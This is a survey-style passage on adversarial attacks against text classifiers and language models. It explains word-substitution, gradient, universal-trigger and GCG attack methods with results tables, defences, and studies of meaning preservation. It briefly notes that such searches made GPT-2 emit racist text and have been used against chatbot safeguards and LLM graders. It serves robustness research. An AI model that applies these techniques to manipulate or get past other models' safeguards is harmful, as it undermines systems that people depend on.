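2. For the highest-ranked word, it takes up to 50 of the nearest words in a table of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. Their cosine similarity with the original must be above 0.7.
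3. It discards candidates with a different part of speech and those that change the sentence too much, according to a separate model that turns sentences into vectors.
4. It queries the target model with each remaining candidate. If any of them change the label, it chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops.
5. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct class's probability most, and moves on to the next word.

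Take the review "a warm and funny film". All the probabilities in this table are invented:

| Step | Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | a warm and funny film | 96% |
| Delete "funny" | a warm and film | 61% |
| Delete "warm" | a and funny film | 80% |
| Delete "film" | a warm and funny | 93% |
| Replace "funny" | a warm and amusing film | 88% |
| Replace "funny" | a warm and comical film | 70% |
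| Replace "warm" | a tender and comical film | 63% |
| Replace "warm" | a cordial and comical film | 42% |

The scores are 35 points for "funny", 16 for "warm" and 3 for "film", so the attack starts with "funny". "Comedy" fails the part-of-speech check because it is a noun, and the sentence check should reject "laughable". Of the two remaining candidates, "comical" lowers the probability of the positive label more, so the attack keeps it. Replacing "warm" with "cordial" then lowers the probability below 50%, and the label becomes negative. The attack needs ten queries, including two for deleting "a" and "and", because it scores these words before removing them from the ranking.

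TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on film-review sentences, which have 20 words on average. It changed 16.7% of the words and made 166 queries per sentence.

### BERT-Attack

TextFooler proposes the same synonyms for a word regardless of context. In one failure, it changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead gets substitutes from a masked language model, a model trained to fill in hidden words. It uses the original BERT to attack versions of BERT trained as classifiers.

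BERT-Attack ranks words by how much the correct class's logit falls when each one is replaced with a mask token. It then gives the whole sentence to the language model once, with no words masked, and takes the most likely words at each position as candidate replacements. The sentence is left unmasked because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", the model might just as well predict "dog".

Rare words take more steps to replace because the tokeniser splits them into pieces. With $K$ suggestions for each of $t$ pieces, there are $K^t$ combinations, or 1,000 for ten suggestions and three pieces. The attack uses the language model to rank these by plausibility. Words with opposite meanings often fit the same context, so for reviews the attack also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

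Li and colleagues compared the two attacks on BERT classifiers:

| Dataset and average length | Clean accuracy | Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 43 words | 94.2% | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| | | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| Yelp reviews, 157 words | 95.6% | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| | | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
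| IMDB film reviews, 215 words | 90.9% | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| | | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| Fake-news detection, 885 words | 97.8% | TextFooler | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| | | BERT-Attack | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |

BERT-Attack reduced accuracy slightly more than TextFooler did, while changing fewer words and making fewer than two-thirds as many queries. It was also faster, taking 16 seconds per IMDB review compared with 42 for TextFooler and 2,582 for the genetic attack.

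A later test reversed this ranking. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran both attacks on AG News, TextFooler succeeded in 79.0% of cases and BERT-Attack in 29.9%. The accuracies in the table imply success rates of 87% for TextFooler and 89% for BERT-Attack. The later test used a different BERT classifier and may also have used stricter constraints, so BERT-Attack's advantage probably depends on its settings.

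### What greedy search misses

A greedy search keeps the best edit at each step and never reconsiders it. In the example above, it chose "comical" (70%) over "amusing" (88%). Suppose no substitute for "warm" had then brought the probability below 55%, but "a tender and amusing film" would have lowered it to 45%. The search would have failed although a solution existed, because it had already rejected "amusing".

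Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the best $b$ texts at each step instead of one. A genetic algorithm or a particle swarm keeps a whole population of altered texts and combines parts of the better ones. These methods need many more queries. In the tests by Yoo and colleagues, with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, the results against BERT were:

| Search | Yelp: success rate | Yelp: queries | Film-review sentences: success rate | Film-review sentences: queries |
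|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank words once, then greedy | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy over all words at every step | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, $b = 8$ | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

TextFooler ranks the words once and handles each word once, so the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. Greedy search over all words starts again after every edit, so its number of queries grows with the square of the length. For a short sentence, beam search is practical and finds clearly more adversarial examples. For a long review, it takes about 40 times as many queries as ranking once and raises the success rate by 13 points.

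Studies disagree on how much ranking words by importance helps an attack. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on film-review sentences, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking. Yoo and colleagues found almost no difference on such sentences, where the attack succeeded 53.4% of the time in random order and 54.0% in ranked order. The results probably differ because Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words changed, while Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue through the whole sentence. A random order then eventually reaches the important words, but usually after more unnecessary changes.

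### The price of queries

Queries cost money, and thousands of near-identical ones may alert the system's owner. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, estimated that an attack with 1,000 queries of 500 characters each would cost $0.50 to $1 on Google's cloud service. They reduced the number of queries by using the results of earlier ones. A simple statistical model predicts which words are worth attacking, so the attacker doesn't have to test every word of each new text by deleting it. The method also records which direction in the space of word vectors did the most damage in the last replacement, and tests only synonyms that lie in a similar direction.

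With these changes, a TextFooler-style attack on IMDB reviews needed 404 queries instead of 1,134 and did about the same damage. Li and Yang describe the overall reduction in queries as 3- to 30-fold, but for this attack it was just under 2-fold on Yelp and AG News. The largest reductions were for the genetic attack, where they also changed the population size and the number of rounds.

Some systems return only a label, so the attacker cannot see whether an edit has lowered the correct class's probability. Attacks on such systems often replace words with random synonyms until the label changes, then improve the text while keeping the label wrong. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *LBA* that most of these attacks are greedy, because they choose replacements one word at a time and do not revisit them.

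The alternative attack proposes a random synonym at one of the already altered positions. It compares the new text with the current one using a score that rewards similarity, fluency and edits at positions where edits have often changed the label before. If the comparison passes a random threshold, the attack queries the model. This randomness means the attack sometimes accepts a lower-scoring text, which can help it escape a local optimum. It can also revise any earlier choice.

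With 50 queries per film-review sentence, this attack on BERT changed an average of 14.0% of the words, compared with 21.6% for the best earlier label-only attack. All the label-only attacks had the same success rate, 90.7%, because they started from the same randomly altered texts. TextFooler, which uses the model's output probabilities, succeeded only 13.7% of the time with 50 queries but 73.2% with 150. It needs about 20 queries just to rank the words of a 20-word sentence.

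### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify text from an instruction alone (zero-shot classification) or after further training on labelled examples (fine-tuning). In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches with a label-only attack limited to 100 queries.

PivotAttack searches for a small set of words that is enough to keep the model's prediction the same. It tests each candidate set by leaving those words unchanged, altering the others at random and counting how often the label stays the same. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" was not enough to keep the label on its own, but "great" and "character" together were. The attack then replaces the words in the set with near-synonyms. Testing words together can reveal combinations that a ranking of single words would miss, although PivotAttack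 still builds each set greedily, one word at a time.

Its success rates were:

| Dataset | BERT | Gemma 3, zero-shot | Qwen2.5-1.5B, zero-shot | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 47.5% | 62.2% | 44.1% | 32.1% |
| SST-2, also film reviews | 30.6% | 54.6% | 52.6% | 29.6% |
| Yelp | 9.7% | 39.8% | 16.1% | 3.9% |
| Amazon | 15.5% | 34.9% | 21.8% | 6.5% |
| Yahoo | 39.7% | 88.7% | 93.5% | 46.2% |

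Gemma 3 was easier to fool than BERT on every dataset, although it is a much newer model. The two Qwen columns are the most informative comparison because they show the same model with and without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate on all five datasets, so training for the task seems to help more than using a newer language model.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues report much higher success rates. With 50 queries per film-review sentence, the label changed in 89.6% of cases for Llama 2 7B, 96.6% for Vicuna 7B and 71.7% for a version of GPT-4o mini. On Yelp, with 200 queries, the rates were 63.1%, 74.7% and 50.7%. Since these rates come from the shared starting texts, they mostly show that the models change their answers when enough words are replaced with random synonyms. The final texts for GPT-4o mini still differed from the originals in about a fifth of their words, and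 for some of them the original label may no longer be correct.

Two studies ran TextHoaxer, an older label-only attack, against BERT on film-review sentences with 100 queries. Guo, Zhong and colleagues measured a success rate of 93.6% with 16.9% of words changed, while Liang and colleagues measured 37.0% with 4.9% changed. Different limits on the number of changed words probably explain most of the gap.

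Other recent attacks target larger models. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to write the altered text and check that it stays similar to the original. It often succeeded against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B before any repeated refinement. *SEP-Attack* (2026) relies on transfer, and its targets included Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, and the attacks' success rates against the newer models could be quite different.

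## Gradient attacks on text

With white-box access, an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's embedding, just as with an image's pixels. The gradient shows which way to move the embedding, but almost no point in that direction is the embedding of a token. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens occupies only 30,000 points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker who has to submit text can use only those points.

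The simplest way around this is to take a gradient step, as in PGD, and then round to the nearest token. But rounding undoes small steps. For example, suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the current token $a$ is at (0.2, 0.4), and the gradient $g$ is (0.8, −0.5). A step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (0.28, 0.35), which is still far closer to $a$ than to another token at (0.9, 0.1). Rounding picks the other token only when the step exceeds 0.41 times the gradient, and the gradient may no longer be accurate over that distance. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, tried rounding and found that it converged more slowly than scoring the available tokens directly. A masked language model can also turn the altered embeddings back into words, as *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language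 Models* (2022) describes.

### Scoring every swap with one gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced the direct scoring. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ moves the embedding from $e_a$ to $e_b$, so the loss changes by approximately

$$(e_b - e_a)\cdot g$$

In the two-dimensional example, two candidates get these scores:

| Candidate | Difference from $a$ | Estimated change in loss |
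|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.7, −0.3) | 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | (−0.1, 0.5) | −0.08 − 0.25 = −0.33 |

The attacker chooses the first candidate, because the second should make the model more accurate. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position, and scoring each candidate then takes only a dot product. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a 20-token sentence has nearly 600,000 possible single-token swaps, and testing them all directly would take a forward pass for each.

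Ebrahimi and colleagues developed the method for characters. They attacked a model that sorts news stories into four categories, using convolutional and recurrent layers rather than a Transformer. To combine several edits, they recomputed the gradient after each one and kept the ten best partial solutions. They treated an insertion as a series of replacements, because it shifts the word's later characters by one place.

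The attack fooled the model on more than 90% of the stories while changing at most 10% of the characters, even when success required the model to be 90% confident in the wrong category. Changing only "mood" to "mooP" made the model reclassify a story about Soweto's centenary from world news to science and technology. Crowd workers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% on the original stories to 85.7% on the altered ones.

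Replacing whole words proved much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that classifies film reviews, allowing only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. With one or two replacements, they found 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly.

### Where the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from $e_a$ to $e_b$. An attacker on images can choose a step small enough for this to be nearly true, but the length of a token swap is fixed by the two embeddings. Suppose the loss in the example also has a curvature term of $-1.5\|e_b-e_a\|^2$. The squared distance to the first candidate is 0.58, so the true change is 0.71 − 0.87 = −0.16, and the swap with the highest estimated increase lowers the loss. For a step a tenth as long, the curvature would subtract only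 0.009 from an estimated rise of 0.071.

The highest swap scores tend to be the least reliable, because distant embeddings produce large dot products and a linear estimate gets worse with distance. Two swaps that each raise the loss may also cancel out when combined, so HotFlip needs a new gradient after every edit.

HotFlip did poorly in later tests on Transformers. In *TextGrad*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) let several attacks change up to 25% of the words in film-review sentences. HotFlip succeeded in 56.1% of cases against BERT, 23.3% against RoBERTa and 18.4% against ALBERT, the last two being later models of the same type. TextFooler, which uses no gradients, succeeded in 82.8%, 69.4% and 69.8% of cases against the same three models. The attacks drew their substitute words from different sources, so HotFlip's gradient-based estimate probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

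### One trigger for many inputs

The same estimate can find a universal trigger, a short string that causes errors when someone adds it to almost any input. Wallace and colleagues search for a trigger $t$ that minimises the average loss for a chosen wrong class $\tilde y$ over many texts $x$:

$$\min_t\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L(f(t;x),\tilde y)\right]$$

The search works like this:

1. Start with a neutral trigger, such as "the the the", in front of a batch of texts.
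2. Compute the gradient at each trigger position and average it over the batch.
3. Score every token in the vocabulary with HotFlip's estimate and keep the best few, for example 20, at each position.
4. Run the model on the batch with these candidates and keep the triggers with the lowest actual loss.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

Step 4 corrects much of the error in the estimate, which now only has to produce a good shortlist.

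For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues kept sentiment words out of their triggers. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced a recurrent network's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced it on negative ones from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better. Accuracy on positive reviews was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

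A single added word was enough to mislead a model on SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The team searched for such words using two models and tested them on a third. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence reduced the third model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5% on pairs where the first sentence implies the second. "Nobody" could make a human reader see a contradiction too, so this example is open to doubt. But "championship", which has no such meaning, reduced the accuracy to 0.8%.

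These triggers work partly because of the training data. Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word in SNLI's second sentences is associated with each label, and "nobody" had the strongest association with contradiction. Words chosen from this ranking alone, without any gradient, lowered accuracy almost as much as the triggers did, so an attacker may need only the dataset. For instance, adding "no" reduced one model's accuracy on implied sentences to 2.3%.

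Triggers also transfer to other models, though unevenly. The team built a trigger containing the words "new york" for a model that finds answers in a paragraph, and the model gave "new york" as its answer to 46.7% of "where" questions. This trigger succeeded only 5.9% of the time on a second model with different embeddings, but a trigger built on two copies of the original model, trained from different random starting points, succeeded on it 30.7% of the time. GPT-2 was the main Transformer in the study. A six-token trigger made it produce racist text and also worked on a version three times as large.

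The early triggers are easy to spot because they make no sense. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, looked for more natural ones by allowing only common part-of-speech sequences and penalising phrases that GPT-2 considers unlikely. One result was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and the best such triggers reduced accuracy on positive film reviews to 4%. However, a review that opens with those words is arguably no longer positive, so the model's new answer may be correct.

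Their comparison of simpler methods is more informative:

| Method | Trigger | Accuracy on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | – | 91.0% |
| Gradient step, then nearest token | not its forefront | 68.0% |
| Chosen by hand | bad bad bad | 37.8% |
| Random search | pointless sooooo lifeless | 11.3% |
| Wallace and colleagues' search | sucks lifeless lifeless | 8.6% |

Rounding to the nearest token did worst, as expected from the geometry. Random search did almost as well as the gradient method, so the gradient adds little when sentiment words are allowed.

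### Searching over probabilities instead of tokens

Guo and colleagues' gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) replaces the discrete choice of tokens with a continuous one by optimising a probability for every token at every position. For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it keeps an $n \times V$ matrix of scores, $\Theta$. A softmax turns row $i$ into probabilities $\pi_i$, from which the attacker can later draw the token at position $i$.

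The attack starts with a score of 12 or 15 for each original token and zero for all other tokens. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, that gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%, respectively. The attack then searches for which probabilities to shift.

Drawing a token is a discrete event with no useful gradient, so the attack uses a smooth substitute called the Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise $g_{ij}$ from a Gumbel distribution to each score and computes

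$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp((\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T)}{\sum_v \exp((\Theta_{iv}+g_{iv})/T)}$$

For example, three tokens, "film", "movie" and "picture", with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the noise added to these scores is 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3, "movie" has the highest total. At a temperature $T$ of 1, the formula gives "movie" 58% and "film" 39%. At 0.1, it gives "movie" 98%, which is nearly a definite choice. Over many draws, the share in which each token has the highest total approaches that token's probability. The noise does not depend on $\Theta$, so the attacker can compute how a change in any score would change the result.

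The model receives a mixed embedding at each position, the average of all token embeddings weighted by these probabilities:

$$e(\tilde\pi_i) = \sum_j \tilde\pi_{ij}\,e_j$$

No text corresponds to such a mixture, but the model can process it like any other vector, and the gradient passes through it to $\Theta$. The attack minimises the sum of three terms:

- An untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, with a required lead $\kappa$ of 3, 5 or 10 logits.
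- A fluency penalty, which is high when a language model considers the text unlikely.
- A meaning penalty based on BERTScore. This compares each original token with the most similar token in the new text, using vectors that depend on context, and gives rare words more weight.

Because all three terms have gradients, Guo and colleagues' attack can balance them during the search, whereas TextFooler can only discard unsuitable candidates. Without the fluency penalty, their attack produced fragments such as "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage".

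After 100 optimisation steps with ten random draws each, the attacker samples real tokens from the final probabilities and tests the text on the model. Some samples fail because the model behaves differently on real tokens than on mixtures, so the white-box attack tries up to 100 samples and stops at the first one that causes an error. Retokenising the text changes about 2% of the tokens, but this rarely makes a successful attack fail, and the reported accuracies account for it.

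### How well the distributional attack works

Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 texts per dataset. For the transfer attack, they optimised the probabilities on GPT-2 and tried the samples on BERT. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each attack, followed by the average cosine similarity between the original and altered texts, calculated from a separate sentence model's vectors.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | White-box attack | Transfer from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack |
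|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% (0.82) | 8.8% (0.69) | 10.6% (0.63) |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.7% (0.92) | 2.6% (0.83) | 5.1% (0.77) |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% (0.92) | 8.5% (0.92) | 11.4% (0.86) |

The white-box attack was about as effective on other Transformers. On IMDB, it reduced accuracy from 93.8% to 7.6% for GPT-2 and from 87.6% to 0.1% for XLM, a multilingual model.

The transfer attack was more effective than BERT-Attack and needed fewer queries to the target model (107 instead of 213 on AG News, and 116 instead of 454 on IMDB). These counts leave out the 1,000 mixtures that the attacker first runs through GPT-2 for each text. The transfer attack needs only the target's predicted label, whereas BERT-Attack uses the target's scores. The figures for BERT-Attack match those that its developers had published for their own BERT classifier, so the two attacks may not have been tested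 on the same model.

On Yelp, the transfer attack reduced BERT's accuracy more than the white-box attack did, probably because the transfer attack could try more samples and, as the lower similarity suggests, changed the texts more. Guo and colleagues found that a lower weight on the meaning penalty allowed larger changes, and the results transferred better. Samples optimised on GPT-2 also reduced accuracy on AG News from 94.7% to 7.5% for ALBERT and to 10.7% for RoBERTa.

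A high similarity score does not guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. In one example, the first sentence says pesticide concentrations should not exceed official limits, and the second says there is "no assigned value" for the maximum. The attack changed "no" to "varying", and the model's prediction changed from contradiction to implication. A person might well change their answer too, because the new sentence no longer denies that limits exist.

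The attack also looks weaker when it can change fewer words. The white-box result on AG News corresponds to a 97% success rate, but Hou and colleagues measured 70.3% on the same dataset with their limit of 25% of words changed. GBDA itself penalises lost meaning but sets no fixed limit on the number of changes, which probably explains much of the difference.

Estimates of GBDA's speed differ too. Guo and colleagues reported 20 seconds per example, about the same as BERT-Attack. Hou and colleagues measured 11.4 seconds on short film-review sentences, against 1.7 for BERT-Attack. Query-based attacks such as BERT-Attack have fewer words to test in a short text, while GBDA still runs its 100 steps.

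Another limitation is that the method can replace tokens but cannot insert or delete them. The matrix is also large, with about 1.5 million scores for a text of 50 tokens, although a successful attack may change only a few words.

### Later searches over tokens

Hou and colleagues' attack, TextGrad, reduces the number of variables. A masked language model first suggests substitutes for each token, as in BERT-Attack. TextGrad then optimises the probability of changing each position and the probability of choosing each substitute. With 50 substitutes per position, a text of 50 tokens needs 2,550 variables.

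At each step, TextGrad draws 20 complete texts from these probabilities and averages their gradients, so the model processes real tokens during the search rather than mixtures. As in PGD, a projection after each update keeps the expected number of changed positions within the budget and makes the substitutes' probabilities add up to one. Once the label changes, the attack loss is zero and only the fluency penalty guides the search.

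TextGrad succeeded against BERT on 93.5% of film-review sentences, compared with 85.7% for GBDA. Greedy search is a more informative comparison because it generated substitutes in the same way as TextGrad. It reached 87.8% on these sentences and 60.4% on AG News, where TextGrad reached 74.5%. TextGrad's relative advantage over greedy search was largest when only 5% of the words could change, with success rates of 31.6% and 18.0%. Choosing positions and substitutes together seems to matter most when the attacker can make few changes.

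*Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients only to rank the words of a tweet by importance, and then chooses replacements much as TextFooler does. Ranking with gradients avoids a separate query for every word.

Researchers attacking large language models have mostly returned to HotFlip's estimate, using it in a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG resembles the search for universal triggers but usually builds a separate string for each input. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used GCG to attack language models fine-tuned as classifiers. The attack added ten tokens to the end of each text and revised them over ten rounds. In each round, it used the estimate to select 256 candidates per position, ran the model on a random 128 of the resulting swaps, and kept the swap with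 the highest actual loss.

For comparison, they also replaced all ten tokens at random up to 500 times. On IMDB reviews, the success rates were:

| Model | Training | Random tokens | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 93% | 97% |
| | Adversarial | 8% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Ordinary | 98% | 99% |
| | Adversarial | 7% | 35% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary | 73% | 97% |
| | Adversarial | 5% | 19% |

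The adversarial training in this table used examples made with GCG. Against the two larger models with ordinary training, random tokens worked almost as well as the gradient search. After adversarial training, random tokens no longer did, so testing with them alone would have made the models look much more robust than they were. Part of GCG's advantage may come from extra attempts, since its ten rounds test 1,280 swaps. Each rate is based on at most 100 reviews, so small differences are unreliable.

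Adding tokens leaves the original review intact, so a person would usually still give the original answer. But the ten tokens may look like nonsense, and a reader could easily notice them.

Larger models are not reliably harder to attack this way. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against Pythia classifiers of different sizes. On IMDB, it succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion. But on spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. The success rate rose steadily as the attacker used more computation, so the low rate on IMDB does not mean that the largest model was safe. Howe and colleagues chose a different attack strength for each task, so their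 rates are not directly comparable between tasks or with those of He and colleagues.

GCG can tolerate an imprecise gradient because it checks its shortlist against the actual loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore predicts the gradient, which avoids the backward pass, and leaves the rest of the search unchanged. *GradingAttack* (2026) uses token search to try to obtain a particular grade from language models that grade students' answers. Researchers have also used related searches to attack chatbots' safeguards.

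## How small changes are measured in text and in images

To keep the correct answer unchanged, image attacks limit the change to the pixels, and text attacks count edits or compare vectors. These substitutes for human judgement work quite differently:

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Colour values, which can change by tiny amounts | Tokens from a fixed vocabulary |
| What the budget limits | The largest change to any value, or the total distance | The number of changed words or characters, often with a minimum similarity score |
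| Use of gradients | Directly, to change the pixels | To rank possible swaps, or to adjust probabilities from which the attacker later draws tokens |
| Does a person notice? | Usually not, if the budget is small | The change is in plain view, but a reader without the original may miss it |
| Does the correct answer survive? | Almost always, if the budget is small | It depends on the particular edit |

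Image files store discrete values too, but the steps between them are very small. With a budget of one brightness step, each of the 150,528 colour values in a standard picture can rise, fall or stay the same. That gives about $10^{71{,}820}$ versions, which a person could hardly tell apart. The 20-word sentence in the earlier example has only about $10^{34}$ altered versions, and each contains at least one different word. The 2021 survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* therefore describes text attacks as changes that people can see but should not alter the meaning.

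### One edit that reverses the meaning

A small edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whether edits are counted in words or characters. Adding "not" to "The bridge is safe" takes one word edit, or four character edits including the space. Changing "The bridge is now safe" to "The bridge is not safe" takes only one character edit.

A budget of one word allows harmless changes, such as "film" to "movie", but also changes that alter the meaning. For images, a small enough $L_\infty$ budget allows only harmless changes. If no colour value changes by more than one brightness step, an ordinary photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the attacker doesn't have to check each perturbation. Text has no such budget, so an attack on text also needs rules about which edits to allow.

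*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) sorts the rules for how an attack may change a text into four kinds. They can require the new text to keep the original meaning, be grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, or look unaltered to a reader. Which rules matter depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, while people who share illegal PDFs may not mind that a file has obviously been altered.

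An edit can keep a text's meaning but change the correct answer, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" and the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. An edit can also change the meaning without changing the correct answer. For example, a film review can lose much of its detail and still be clearly positive.

### The dispute over word substitutions

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that an attack's changes preserved the meaning. They set the passing score at 4, or "agree". TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then changed its label from positive to negative, a reasonable label for the new sentence.

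The team then made TextFooler's rules stricter. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, raised the minimum between whole sentences to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The average ratings rose to about 4, but the attack's success rates against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. A more thorough search raised the success rate only slightly. On film-review sentences, a genetic algorithm succeeded in 12.0% of cases using about 4,400 queries per text, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's greedy search using 27 queries per text.

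Some of the remaining examples are clear errors by the model. BERT rated "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but rated it as positive when "film" became "films".

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a harsher conclusion in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran the attacks TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS and BAE on BERT, using AG News stories and Yelp reviews. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, while BAE, like BERT-Attack, gets its substitutes from a masked language model.

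For each attack, crowd workers judged 100 pairs of original and substitute words without context and another 100 substitutions within a short piece of the text. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues counted a substitution as valid if its average rating reached 5, or "somewhat agree". In context, 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 3% of BAE's were valid.

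Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every substitution in it is valid. If a share $q$ of substitutions is valid and a share $p(i)$ of attacks changes $i$ words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

With a $q$ of 24%, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, but only a 1.4% chance if it changes three. Over all attacks, the estimated share that are valid is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. The claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning comes from these estimates.

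The formula behind the 4% estimate treats the substitutions in a text as independent, which they are not. Hauser and colleagues argue that the estimate is probably too high, partly because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But good substitutions may also cluster in texts where suitable synonyms are easy to find, which would make the estimate too low. In the extreme case, if every attack changed the same number of words and each text had only good or only bad substitutions, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. Most would still fail the test, so the conclusion that valid attacks are a minority is much more certain than the 4% figure.

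### A defence that cuts success below 5%

Hauser and colleagues also tested a defence with two steps. The first is data augmentation. During training, it uses gradients to find the most important words in each text, replaces them with random words above a minimum similarity, and trains on both versions. The second is a post-processing step that runs whenever the model classifies a text. It makes eight copies, replaces 40% of the words in each at random, leaving out very common words, and adds up the model's logits for the copies. TextFooler's success rates were:

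| Dataset | No defence | Data augmentation | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 85.0% | 52.4% | 3.9% |
| Yelp | 90.5% | 29.8% | 4.4% |

Clean accuracy fell by only about 0.7 percentage points. But the results below 5% do not cover an attacker who prepares for the defence. TextFooler searched for errors in the model without the post-processing step, so that step only had to undo finished attacks. An attacker could instead query the whole system, a test Hauser and colleagues leave to future work.

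A flaw in TextFooler explains part of its high success rate. After each substitution, it compared the new sentence with the previous version rather than with the original, so small changes could add up to a large one. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare with the original, keeping the same thresholds and adding no defence, its success rate fell to 25.0% on AG News and 49.2% on Yelp.

They also point out that the stricter thresholds of Morris and colleagues reject many substitutions that people accept. A more accurate filter might therefore let more valid attacks through.

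### Whether readers keep the original label

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people about more than 3,000 original and altered reviews. The altered reviews came from nine word-substitution attacks. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative, which directly checks the correct label, and guessed whether a computer had altered it.

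They gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for a drop of about 17 percentage points. Four of the attacks appear in both this study and that of Hauser and colleagues:

| Attack | Substitutions that preserved the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Reviews that kept their label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
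| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order but give very different impressions of how bad they are. Reviews altered by TextFooler kept their label about as often as unaltered reviews, with no significant difference, even though most of its substitutions failed the test of whether they preserved meaning. On reviews altered by BAE, people did little better than guessing. An attack can therefore distort what a review says without changing whether it is positive, so many of TextFooler's successes against sentiment classifiers still meet the definition of an adversarial example.

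Small changes are more likely to alter the correct answer in tasks that depend on exact meaning. *AdvExpander* (2020) tested TextFooler on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. People's accuracy on the altered questions dropped to 71.5%, partly because of substitutions such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

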